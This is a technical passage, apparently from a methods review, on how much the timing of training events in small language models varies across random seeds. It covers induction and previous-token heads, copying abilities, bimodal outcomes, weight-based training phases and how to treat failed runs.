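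Howe's experiments give some evidence that training delays are proportional. In his small transformers, a previous-token head formed about 975 steps before induction, and a forecast based on that fixed gap worked for two new configurations. But halving the learning rate multiplied the gap by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. The ratio between the two times was far steadier: across 80 runs whose emergence times spanned a factor of three, the previous-token head (or a related early signal) typically appeared at 84% of the time to induction, with the middle half of the runs between 82.5% and 86.5%. This is one author's work on small models and artificial languages, so it supports the log scale but doesn't prove that it suits every event.

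The matching average is the geometric mean, the exponential of the mean logarithm. For dates of 1B and 4B tokens, it is 2B, which is twice the earlier date and half the later one. It is a separate assumption that the logarithms follow a normal distribution, and *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* cautions that three or four seeds are too few to check it.

### Steps, tokens or share of the run

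Between families, the choice of clock can change the result. Here are two invented runs.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 2 million | 4 million |
| Length of training | 300B tokens | 2,000B tokens |
| Event in steps | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Event in tokens | 3B | 4B |
| Event as a share of the run | 1% | 0.2% |

The event occurs earlier in B by a factor of 1.5 when measured in steps, but earlier in A by a factor of 1.33 when measured in tokens. It occurs earlier in B by a factor of five when measured as a share of the run, mostly because B's developer trained it for longer.

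The percentage of the run completed is rarely a good way to date early events, because extending the training lowers the percentage even if the event happens at the same step. It makes more sense for events that depend on the learning-rate schedule, such as a change late in training as the learning rate approaches zero.

Choosing between steps and tokens is harder, because neither removes the effect of batch size. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with many batch sizes and context lengths, and added six Pythia models. They found that the number of tokens N at which induction heads emerge is approximately

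N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences per batch, C is the context length and T is a constant. Model size made no significant difference. According to this equation, doubling the batch size means that the heads emerge after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens.

If A and B have the same context length and B's batches contain twice as many sequences, batch size alone would move the event from 3B tokens to about 4.6B. B's event came at 4B tokens, which is later than A's but earlier than expected from B's batch size. The exponents apply only to induction heads, so a researcher studying another event would have to estimate new ones.

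Tokens are still the best default unit for dating an event, but they are an imperfect measure of how much text a model has processed, because a token in one family's tokenizer may cover more text than a token in another's. When batch sizes differ, it is sensible to give the date in steps too, and to treat the order as unresolved if one model reaches the event earlier than another in tokens but later in steps.

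Some researchers measure progress by a quantity inside the network instead of by training steps. Chen and colleagues replotted their curves against the overall size of the weights, and the changes remained abrupt. This is a useful check that a jump is not a product of the time axis, but it does little to show in which of two families the jump came earlier.

### Measurement noise and seed spread

Two runs can also get different dates because the measurement is noisy. Different test sentences, a reworded prompt or a new random initialization of the probe could change the date even if the model stays the same. This noise is separate from seed spread, which comes from training.

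More seeds do not reveal all of this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which includes everything that changes a model's answers to fixed questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Variation between training seeds is prediction noise, so ten runs tested on the same twenty sentences may agree closely on a date that would change with twenty different sentences. Baherwani and colleagues observed such shifts even between examples of one copying task.

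Published comparisons suggest that training often contributes at least as much variation as the test items. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a benchmark of 1,000 items implied a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) trains a model to find reused passages in Latin. For the share of searches whose top result was right, the standard deviation across three training seeds was 0.029. The 95% interval over test sentences had a half-width of about 0.03, or about two standard errors, so training contributed about twice as much variation as the test sentences. The paper describes the two sources as comparable, but it compares the seed standard deviation with the half-width rather than the standard error.

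A method called the bootstrap can estimate the noise from the choice of test items using a single checkpoint. The model runs once on, say, 500 items, which gives 500 scores. The bootstrap then draws 500 of those scores at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes their average. After a thousand repetitions of this draw, the standard deviation of the averages estimates the noise. Training a probe several more times on the same activations with different probe seeds shows how much the result varies with the probe seed, and repeating the measurement with several prompt wordings shows how much it varies with the wording.

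The error in the date is roughly the noise in the score divided by the slope of the score against the natural log of the token count. In the invented trajectory, the score rises by 0.15 between 3B and 4B tokens, a log distance of 0.29, so the slope is about 0.52. If the bootstrap gives a noise of 0.02, the error in the date is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. For an ability that improves by only 0.05 per log unit, the same noise would give an error of 0.4 log units, or a factor of about 1.5. The choice of test items therefore adds little error to the date of a head that forms abruptly, but it can be the main source of error in the date of a slow improvement.

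Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the last few checkpoints of each run before computing the standard deviation across seeds. This works well for final scores, but averaging while scores are rising would blur the event, so it is better to require a pass at two consecutive checkpoints. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which used the ten unreleased Llama-2-7B runs, computes the seed standard deviation at each of 21 checkpoints and reports the mean. If runs acquire an ability at different times, their scores may differ widely for a short period and hardly at all before or after, and the mean would understate the spread during that period.

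If each run has its own independent test items, the variance of the measured dates is roughly the seed variance plus the measurement variance. A measured standard deviation of 0.20 with measurement noise of 0.15 would leave a seed spread of √(0.20² − 0.15²), or about 0.13. But most studies use the same items for every run, so an unusually easy set would make all the dates earlier. Subtracting the full measurement variance would then remove too much, because a shift shared by all runs does not add to the spread between them.

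The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues deals with shared test items by drawing runs and items separately, then scoring every drawn run on the same drawn items. It still needs a reasonable number of runs, because three seeds give only ten different sets of runs to draw, no matter how many test items there are.

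## Early attention heads appear at nearly the same time in every seed

Before the PolyPythias runs, the best evidence on when attention heads form came from comparing model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70M to 2.8B parameters. In one of their four tasks, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Trained models rely on name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it. At each checkpoint, the researchers found the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then scored how strongly its heads behaved like name-mover heads, induction heads and two other types. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2B tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between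 2B and 8B tokens, at about the time the model began to succeed at the task.

Each size had only one run, but the agreement between sizes is indirect evidence that the seed has little effect on when these heads appear. If the effect were large, the heads would have appeared at widely different times in these runs. Models with 410M to 2.8B weights learned the name task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as slowly as the 160M model. This smaller difference could be due to either model size or the seed.

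### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott used the nine new PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) to see how consistently previous-token heads develop. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories of about a thousand words each and, at each checkpoint, recorded the score of the head that attended most strongly to the previous token.

This maximum began to climb at around step 1,000, or about 2B tokens, at every size. One smooth curve, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance across all runs and checkpoints. The average correlation between two trajectories was 0.99 within a size and 0.95 across sizes. In the 14M runs, the climb began at about the same step whichever of the ten stories was used as the text. The heads' positions in the network varied much more than their timing.

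Larger models tended to develop these heads earlier. Trott defined the onset as the first step at which the slope of the maximum against the log of the training step exceeded a threshold, and averaged the result over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. Regressing the onset on the logarithm of the number of weights gave a slope of −0.18, with a standard error of 0.05. The onset is presumably also a logarithm, because the effect would be negligible if it were measured in raw steps. If both logarithms have the same base, the onset comes about 46% earlier at 410M weights than at 14M, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 61%.

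Some of this difference may come from the definition, which uses a threshold on how fast the score climbs. The larger models' scores also climbed more steeply and peaked higher, so they would cross that threshold sooner even if they started climbing at the same step.

### What sixteen checkpoints can resolve

Trott measured each run at 16 checkpoints. He lists them as all those available up to and including step 1,000, followed by steps 1,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Pythia has twelve checkpoints up to step 1,000, so the total comes to 16 only if the second "1,000" is a misprint for another step, presumably a later one. Either way, at most one checkpoint fell between steps 1,000 and 50,000 (2.1B to 105B tokens).

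The grid is therefore coarse where the heads appear. The expected onset from Trott's fitted curve falls between steps 512 and 2,000, a fourfold range.

The standard error of the slope gives a rough idea of how much the 36 onsets varied. With nine runs at each of these four sizes, the standard error should be about the scatter around the regression line divided by 7.4, which reflects how far apart the sizes are on the natural-log scale. A standard error of 0.05 then implies a scatter of about 0.37, again assuming that both variables are logarithms with the same base. The seed spread is probably smaller, because the scatter also includes the effect of the coarse grid and any departure of the four sizes from a straight line.

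### How a high correlation can hide a delay

Two seeds can correlate at 0.99 even if a head's trajectory climbs at different times in each, because most of the trajectory is a long flat start and a long plateau, and these match at nearly every checkpoint. The two invented runs below illustrate this with 16 checkpoints, the same number as Trott's.

| | Ten checkpoints up to step 256 | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Four later checkpoints |
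|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Run B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Run B takes about twice as many steps as run A to reach a score of 0.10, yet their correlation is 0.96, and a single curve drawn midway between them has an R² of 0.98. The correlation rises to 0.98 when the delay is reduced to a factor of 1.5, and to 0.99 at a factor of about 1.35. The exact values depend on the shape of the curves, but they show that Trott's correlations are compatible with delays of about a third between seeds.

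Correlation also doesn't reflect how high each run's scores are. If one run's scores were half of another's at every checkpoint, the two would correlate perfectly, although the first would cross a fixed threshold later or never. A more direct way to compare timing is to shift one trajectory along the log-step axis until it best matches the other, and report the size of the shift. This method needs several checkpoints from the period when the scores are rising.

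The averages may also obscure some unusual pairs. Trott reports that the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.04 within a size and 0.003 between sizes. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, an average of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.04 means that a few pairs must match much less well than the rest. However, the paper may have printed the two standard deviations the wrong way round.

Using the smallest model as the baseline may exaggerate how much sizes differ compared with seeds. Trott mapped all the runs by how well their trajectories correlated, then divided the typical distance between sizes by the typical distance between seeds of one size. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14M model, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M. He attributes the lower ratios partly to larger differences between seeds and partly to the larger sizes being more similar to one another.

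### Ambiguous words on the full grid

*Start Making Sense(s)* fills the gap in Trott's grid for the 14M model by using all 154 checkpoints for the same nine seeds. It uses ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", to examine the models' behaviour as well as their attention.

The test has 504 pairs of sentences that share a noun, and people had already rated how closely related the noun's meanings were in each pair. For each checkpoint, the experimenters measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the noun in the two sentences. They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these distances explained. If a model represents a noun such as "lamb" identically in both sentences, the distance is zero and doesn't reflect the difference in meaning that people see.

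In the original 14M run, this share was close to its final value of 15% by step 2,000, after 1.4% of training. The nine other seeds finished at different levels, but their performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints. In every seed, attention from the noun to the word that settled its meaning rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

The experimenters also compared the probabilities each model gave to normal and reversed word orders, such as "wooden beam" and "beam wooden". Across the seeds, the preference for the normal order shifted abruptly at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. This preference predicted performance on the ambiguous nouns better than the training step did. The results support a common period of rapid learning, but they don't show that one ability depends on the other.

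If the attention event falls in that gap in all nine runs, repeating the earlier ten-run calculation for nine runs limits the seed spread to about 0.32. This limit is slightly too strict for an event dated by its largest rise, because the gap is proportionally wider than the ones after it and can contain the largest rise even when the middle of the climb comes a little after step 2,000.

These results may also overlap with Trott's more than they seem to, because the word that disambiguates the noun comes immediately before it, so any previous-token head scores well on this attention measure. When the experimenters inserted "kind of" or a similar phrase between the two words, one of the two main heads in the original 14M run attended mostly to the end of the inserted phrase. The behavioural scores provide separate evidence, but the attention scores largely show when the same kind of head appears,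 at finer intervals.

### Induction heads in three seeds per setting

The most precise evidence comes from Aoyama and colleagues, who repeated some of their induction-head experiments with new seeds. They trained a two-layer model with 50M weights on the same sample of 1B tokens, with three runs for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. In describing this check, they don't specify whether the seed changed the data order as well as the initial weights.

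Their results have no stated unit, but they agree with the equation for emergence times only if they are base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. The table below converts the averages to steps and tokens, and the standard deviations to the natural-log scale.

| Sequences per batch | Context length | Emergence in steps | Emergence in tokens | Seed spread | Nearest checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
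| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21M | 0.14 | 20M, 30M |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28M | 0.15 | 20M, 30M |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53M | 0.07 | 50M, 60M |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94M | 0.02 | 90M, 100M |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127M | 0.05 | 100M, 200M |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426M | 0.08 | 400M, 500M |

Aoyama and colleagues describe the 95% confidence intervals as tight, and the intervals are narrow compared with the differences between settings. But with only three runs, the standard interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. In the setting with 16 sequences of 256 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.4 either way.

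Combining the six groups gives a better estimate of the seed spread, about 0.10, which is the square root of their average variance. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.16 if all six settings share the same spread. The individual standard deviations range from 0.02 to 0.15, which is unsurprising with three runs per group. If the published standard deviations were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 3 instead of 2, the combined estimate rises to 0.12.

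This figure also includes error in the dates, which come from straight-line fits that are less certain where checkpoints are far apart. The two settings with the largest spread both produce induction heads between 20M and 30M tokens, where neighbouring checkpoints differ by a factor of 1.5. The setting with the smallest spread does so between 90M and 100M, where they differ by only 11%. The fifth setting doesn't fit this pattern, because its spread is small even though neighbouring checkpoints differ by a factor of two. That small spread may be largely due to the shape of the fitted lines.

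### Batch size and context length matter far more

Across the six settings, the average emergence time varies by a factor of 25 measured in steps and 20 measured in tokens. On a log scale, each range is about thirty times the spread across seeds.

The effect gets weaker at larger batch sizes. With a context length of 1,024, going from 16 to 128 sequences per batch cuts the number of steps by a factor of 3.3, a change about twelve times the seed spread. Going from 128 to 512 cuts it by a factor of only 1.2, about twice the seed spread. Measured in tokens, this second increase still moves the event substantially, from 127M to 426M.

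Written for the number of steps U instead of the number of tokens, the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to all their models is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is again the batch size and C the context length. Across the 35 models they used, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. They also fitted the equation to four fifths of the models at a time and predicted the rest, which explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the emergence times of the models left out.

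Those are good predictions for dates that vary so widely, but the errors are larger than the seed spread. For the six settings in the table, the equation typically misses the average by about 0.24 on the log scale. With 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 1,900 steps, but the heads emerge at about 2,900. Using the equation to correct for different batch sizes may therefore add more uncertainty than the seeds do.

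The exponents also depend on which settings are used to fit the equation. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to the six settings separately for each seed, the batch-size exponent averaged −0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds. The fit to all 35 models gave −0.37. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 28% with the first exponent and by 23% with the second.

Their results do not show the size effect that Trott found. When they added model size to the equation, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to 0.13, which excludes Trott's slope of −0.18. The two studies date different heads in different ways, so both could be right. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that a larger model's early heads form sooner.

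*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) provides a less precise check from four seeds of a two-layer model with 3M weights. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the order of the batches. Previous-token heads begin to form in the third of five training stages and induction heads in the fourth. The paper reports that the boundaries between stages "differ by small amounts" between seeds, but gives no figures. But a group of spacing tokens separated from the other tokens partway through training in only two of the four seeds.

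### The best estimate of seed spread

The best available estimate of the seed spread for induction heads in small models is about 0.1, which means a typical run forms them within about 10% of the central date. Howe's thirty small transformers give a similar estimate of about 0.07, since their latest date was 1.31 times their earliest and thirty samples from a normal distribution typically span about four standard deviations. Howe trained his models on artificial languages, while Aoyama and colleagues trained theirs on web text.

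| Event and models | Runs | Seed spread | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, 50M GPT-2 models (Aoyama and colleagues) | 18, in six groups of three | 0.10 | Estimate, including some dating error |
| Induction, small transformers (Howe) | 30 | 0.07 | Estimate from the earliest and latest dates |
| Attention to the word before an ambiguous noun, Pythia 14M (*Start Making Sense(s)*) | 9 | Up to about 0.32 | Upper bound set by the grid |
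| Previous-token heads, Pythia 14M to 410M (Trott) | 36, in four groups of nine | Up to about 0.37 | Rough upper bound, including the effect of the grid |

Pythia saved no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so its figures do not show that its seeds vary more than those of the smaller models. The true spread for Pythia's early heads could easily be 0.1 too, but that value comes from other recipes. The largest spread consistent with nine events in that gap is about 0.3. These experiments provide no estimate or upper bound for models with 1B weights or more.

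## Skills and training phases whose timing varies widely

The first attention heads form at about the same time in every seed, but some abilities that depend on attention appear at different times. Baherwani and colleagues measured when four abilities appeared in all fifty PolyPythias runs, ten at each of five sizes. Runs with the same recipe sometimes acquired the same ability at quite different times, and some small models never acquired it.

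### Copying a string

The main test is a copying task. The prompt contains a string of numbers, then repeats it without the last number, which the model has to supply. If the string ends with 8 and 9, the prompt ends with 8 and the correct answer is 9.

Baherwani and colleagues first test the final checkpoint. If the model's top prediction there is wrong, they count the run as never having learned the task. If it is right, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint that passes, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and keeping the half of the run that must contain the change. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. The method assumes that a model never stops answering correctly once it starts, and they report that this held in practice.

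The rule about the final checkpoint still matters, because a run that learned the task and later lost it would count as a failure. That may well happen in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and fell most in the smallest models. Testing every checkpoint of the failed runs would show which of them could copy earlier in training.

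Some seeds never learn the copying prompt at the smaller model sizes, but all ten do at 160M and 410M. Larger models learn it earlier on average, though the timing also varies between seeds of the same size. The paper plots when each seed learns the prompt but does not list the times or report a standard deviation, so it gives no figure for seed-to-seed spread that other studies could use. Anyone who needs one can repeat the search on the public checkpoints, which takes about 400 tests of one short prompt.

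Ten successes in ten runs are also weaker evidence of reliability than they look. If each run had a one-in-four chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about 6% of the time.

Results on the other three tasks depend heavily on the ability being tested. Even small models learn early to complete a word that has already appeared in the text, such as "attention" after "atten". The second task is to continue a numbered list. The third is the task in which John gives a drink to Mary, and Baherwani and colleagues note that most seeds often lack this ability even at about 124M weights. The criterion may explain part of the difficulty, because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank a common word such as "the" above both.

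### What changes at the jump

In each run, the probability of the correct token stays very low and then rises sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues traced this rise to attention patterns by copying them from the later checkpoint into the earlier one.

An attention head's output is the product SV, where S is the table of attention weights and V holds the information available at each position. The researchers ran the later model on the prompt and recorded its table, S′. They then ran the earlier model on the same prompt but made one head compute S′V, which combines the later model's attention with the earlier model's information. The rest of the earlier model ran as usual, and they recorded how much the probability of the correct token changed.

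They did this for every head, discarded heads that were simply turning into attention sinks (heads whose attention to the first token rose at every position), and selected the 16 remaining heads with the largest effect. In the copying task, two of the selected heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

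Replacing the attention patterns of several heads together recovered most of the jump, and replacing more heads recovered more of it. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the task required, except the right patterns. The test probably overstates the importance of the selected heads somewhat, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the same prompt. It also doesn't explain why one seed learns the pattern sooner than another.

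A second set of experiments, on artificial data, suggests a reason. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit showed whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits was odd or even. The model improved in sudden steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had just begun attending to the three bits that determined one of the outputs. The order and timing of these steps differed between seeds.

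When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Most of the delay apparently came from searching for the right positions, and the length of a search can depend heavily on where it starts. However, the heads in this experiment had to attend to fixed positions, while an induction head has to attend to a position that changes with the text. The researchers acknowledge that attention patterns that depend on the text may behave differently.

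### Why one prompt is not enough

Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt to date when a run learned each task, because the dates varied between prompts for the same task, and this variation made the attention heads and the trends across model sizes harder to study. A date from one prompt therefore depends both on how early the run learned to copy in general and on how early it managed to copy that particular string.

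The paper's appendix includes a test of whether a 410M model uses the same heads for different copying prompts. The published counts are consistent with a comparison of two prompts with 16 selected heads each. On average, 6 of the 16 heads were the same, compared with about 1.5 by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads in the original run to 2 in seed 9, which is barely more than chance. Most runs therefore seem to reuse part of the same mechanism for both prompts. But this overlap is only weak evidence about timing, because a seed that learns one prompt unusually early could still learn another late.

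The same appendix weakens the result that every 410M run learns to copy, because success seems to depend on the prompt. The appendix covers only the runs that succeeded on every prompt tried, and it lists seven of the ten. Seeds 2, 3 and 8 are missing, so each presumably failed at least one prompt, although all three passed the main one.

A better design would test the same ability with many prompts and record when each run learns each prompt. Researchers could then check whether the seeds learn in the same order across prompts, and report the share of prompts that each run ever learns.

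Using only a few seeds makes the problem worse. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160M models to test whether a short period of training on artificial data makes abilities emerge sooner. They used four seeds per treatment and tested the models every ten steps. Word completion tended to emerge earlier with the treatment, but they warn that four seeds give limited statistical power when runs vary this much. None of the models learned the copying prompt within 5,000 steps (about 10B tokens), possibly because they trained on a different corpus from Pythia's.

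### When runs fall into two groups

For some abilities, runs either succeed or fail, with few in between. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed this using far more seeds than most studies.

| Task | Seeds per setting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 250 | Sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 |
| Addition | 200 | Length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 |
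| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Up to 80 | Accuracy after resetting and retraining part of Qwen2.5, a released language model |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Sentences for which a grammatical rule and a simpler rule give different answers |

In the addition task, every run of the smallest models failed on the longer numbers. Runs of slightly larger models had either high or low accuracy. The most common score jumped suddenly at one model size, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose much more gradually as model size increased.

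In the question task, the two groups of runs can reflect different rules for forming questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows English grammar produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fit both rules. Three-layer models scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer runs reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Scores therefore varied more between seeds in the larger model, so a seed spread measured at one size may be badly wrong for another.

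To study MMLU without full pre-training, Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 and retrained the model with different seeds. When 5% of the new training data came from MMLU, most runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, one group of runs still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or higher. These runs share most of their starting weights, so they can't show how often full pre-training runs would split this way.

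All-or-nothing scoring could produce two groups artificially, since one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures based on the probability of the right tokens, and they still found two groups. A statistical test for multiple peaks also rejected a single group for MMLU at the 10% mixture and for the question task. The training losses of 80 runs, however, formed one smooth peak, so two runs can have very similar loss curves and still differ completely on a particular skill.

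A mean and standard deviation describe results badly when runs cluster at high and low scores. Suppose seven of ten runs score 100% and three score 0%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 48 percentage points, but no run scored near 70%, and one standard deviation above the mean is an impossible 118%.

A study with the usual small number of seeds can miss the problem entirely. If each run succeeds with probability 0.7, three runs will all have the same outcome 37% of the time, giving a measured standard deviation of zero. If two families both have this success rate, comparisons between one run of each will show different outcomes 42% of the time, and each disagreement would look like a large difference between recipes.

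An average can even fall while successful runs improve. In the counting task, the mean score fell over part of the range as models became wider, then recovered, while the mean among successful runs rose steadily throughout. The overall mean fell because fewer runs succeeded, so reporting the success rate and the scores of successful runs separately is more informative.

Zhao and colleagues measured outcomes at the end of training, not when each run learned the skill. A run that fails may be learning slowly, in which case more training would help, or it may have settled on another solution. A model that consistently moves the first verb seems more likely to have settled on another solution.

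### Training phases in the weights

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for training phases in the model's weights, without using any task. They summarised each checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as the weights' average size, their variance and how unevenly the weight matrices stretch different inputs. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states. Each state tends to produce certain values of the statistics and has some probability of leading to each of the other states. The fitting algorithm adjusts these values and probabilities to make the observed sequences of statistics as likely as it can.

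The resulting training map assigns a state to every checkpoint of a run. Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size because five was close to optimal by a standard criterion that penalises unnecessary complexity.

Their description of how they standardised the statistics could mislead anyone who repeats the method. They write that they standardised across seeds at each checkpoint, so that the mean was zero. Taken literally, this would remove the changes over time that all seeds share, and a common phase consists of those changes. They presumably used the mean over all checkpoints and seeds of one model size.

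The table below gives the average step at which each transition occurs and how much that step varies between seeds. It leaves out seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. For the other sizes, the figure in brackets is the variation divided by the average, which approximates the seed spread when it is small.

| Size | First transition | Second transition | Third transition | Fourth transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
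| 14M | 5k ± 0.7k (0.14) | 38k ± 3.5k (0.09) | 72k ± 2.2k (0.03) | 108k ± 2.7k (0.03) |
| 31M | 7k ± 0.7k (0.10) | 42k ± 2.6k (0.06) | 69k ± 2.1k (0.03) | 104k ± 2.0k (0.02) |
| 70M | 6k ± 0.6k (0.10) | 28k ± 3.1k (0.11) | 58k ± 3.3k (0.06) | 94k ± 2.5k (0.03) |
| 160M | 2k ± 0 | 18k ± 0.8k (0.04) | 61k ± 1.5k (0.02) | 100k ± 1.6k (0.02) |
| 410M | 18k ± 22.6k | 35k ± 24.1k | 73k ± 20.9k | 114k ± 4.9k |

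The paper doesn't define the ± in this table, but it is almost certainly a standard deviation, which van der Wal and colleagues use to measure stability elsewhere. It can't be a standard error, because with eight runs a standard error of 22.6k would imply a standard deviation of about 64k. Dates between 0 and 143k that average 18k can't have a standard deviation above about 51k.

In models of up to 160M parameters, the timing of the transitions is about as consistent across seeds as the timing of induction head formation. The later transitions have the smallest relative spread, partly because a spread of 2,000 steps is a small fraction of 100,000.

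The "2k ± 0" at 160M means only that every run changed state between the consecutive checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

At 410M, the standard deviation of the first transition is larger than its average of 18k steps. Since no run can change state before step 0, the transition steps can't be spread evenly around that average. A single late run could produce this standard deviation. For example, seven runs at step 10,000 and one at step 74,000 have an average of 18k and a standard deviation of 22.6k. If the late run then reached the second and third transitions at about steps 95,000 and 125,000, it would also explain the entries for those transitions. Other sets of steps fit equally well, so a list of each run's transition steps would be much more useful than these summaries.

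The table can't show which size reaches a given phase first, because van der Wal and colleagues fitted a separate hidden Markov model for each size. The second state at 31M need not resemble the second state at 160M. The first transition comes at step 7,000 in one and step 2,000 in the other, but these could be different changes in the weights. States fitted separately to Pythia and OLMo would have the same problem. Getting a common set of states requires applying one fitted hidden Markov model to both families. Van der Wal and colleagues did this across sizes when they used models fitted to the smaller sizes to label the 410M checkpoints.

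Their text also disagrees with the table, placing the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000 when every date in those columns falls between 10,000 and 100,000. The text probably has the wrong powers of ten.

### The failed runs at 410M

Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4 at 410M as outliers in several ways. They first compared each run's final accuracy with the average for its model size, using four benchmarks where all the models beat guessing. Only these two runs had scores more than two standard deviations from the average, and they are also the two whose loss spiked.

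The training maps confirmed the result. Ordinary runs passed through the five states in order, but the two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state as their accuracy dropped sharply. These irregularities began long before the benchmark scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed a map covering at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy, so the maps are little use as an early warning.

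A rule of two standard deviations can easily miss failed runs in a group this small, because poor runs increase the standard deviation used to judge them. If two of ten runs had the same low score and the other eight had identical higher scores, the two would be only 1.9 standard deviations below the average. Checking several benchmarks and the loss curve makes it less likely that a failure will be missed.

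Of the two failed runs, seed 4 seems to have done worse than seed 3. One table in the paper labels the values for each seed as regression coefficients, but they sum to zero and look more like predicted scores. Seed 4's value is about 2.8 standard deviations below the average and seed 3's is only about 0.6 below, while the other eight runs are 0.3 to 0.5 above.

Researchers who use the suite treat these runs differently. Nishida and colleagues set aside one run in which "learning fails" and found stable patterns in the rest. Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at every size. Two seed spreads from the same suite may therefore be based on different sets of runs.

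A baseline should include failed runs if the claim is about everything a training recipe might produce, because dropping them would make the recipe look more predictable than it is. With two failures in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so ten runs are too few to measure that rate well.

Comparisons between published models are affected by which runs developers choose to release. A developer who sees a bad loss spike will often restart from an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run, so published runs are more likely to be healthy. The fairest baseline would then include only healthy runs, provided that the published runs from both families pass the same check for loss spikes. If nobody can inspect the other family's loss curve, it is safer to keep failed runs in the baseline.

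A run should never be excluded because of when the event being measured occurred. Excluding a run because its loss spiked is defensible, but excluding it because its induction heads formed late makes the measured spread across seeds too small. Even if a run's loss spikes, the date of an induction head that formed much earlier, say at step 1,500, may still be valid.

A run's overall performance also does not always indicate whether it has learned a particular skill. Seed 4 had the worst benchmark scores at 410M, but it was one of the seven runs that solved every copying prompt in the appendix of Baherwani and colleagues. Seeds 2 and 8, which van der Wal and colleagues consider ordinary, each failed at least one prompt. Removing the two known outliers would therefore exclude a run that copied successfully while keeping two that sometimes failed.

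Unusual runs can occur even without a new seed. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia 160M with its original seed on a newer version of the training software. As training progressed, this rerun improved much less than the other models at passing on preferences through number sequences. It is therefore best to check for outliers on the measure under study as well as on the loss, and to report results with and without them.

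It is simple to show results for all ten runs and for the eight healthy ones. If a conclusion holds in both cases, the choice between them doesn't matter. If it holds only without the failures, the reader needs to know that the claim is about successful runs.

### Stable on average, variable in detail

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modelling is "largely stable", while Baherwani and colleagues, using the same models, conclude that capabilities "arise randomly". Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Van der Wal's group mostly averaged over whole benchmarks or whole sets of weights, and Baherwani's group tested single prompts.

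Suppose each run has a general tendency to learn a task early or late, with a standard deviation of σ_run on the log scale. Suppose it also has a separate advantage or delay on each prompt, with a standard deviation of σ_prompt. If these are independent, the average log date over m prompts has a seed spread of

s = √(σ_run² + σ_prompt²/m).

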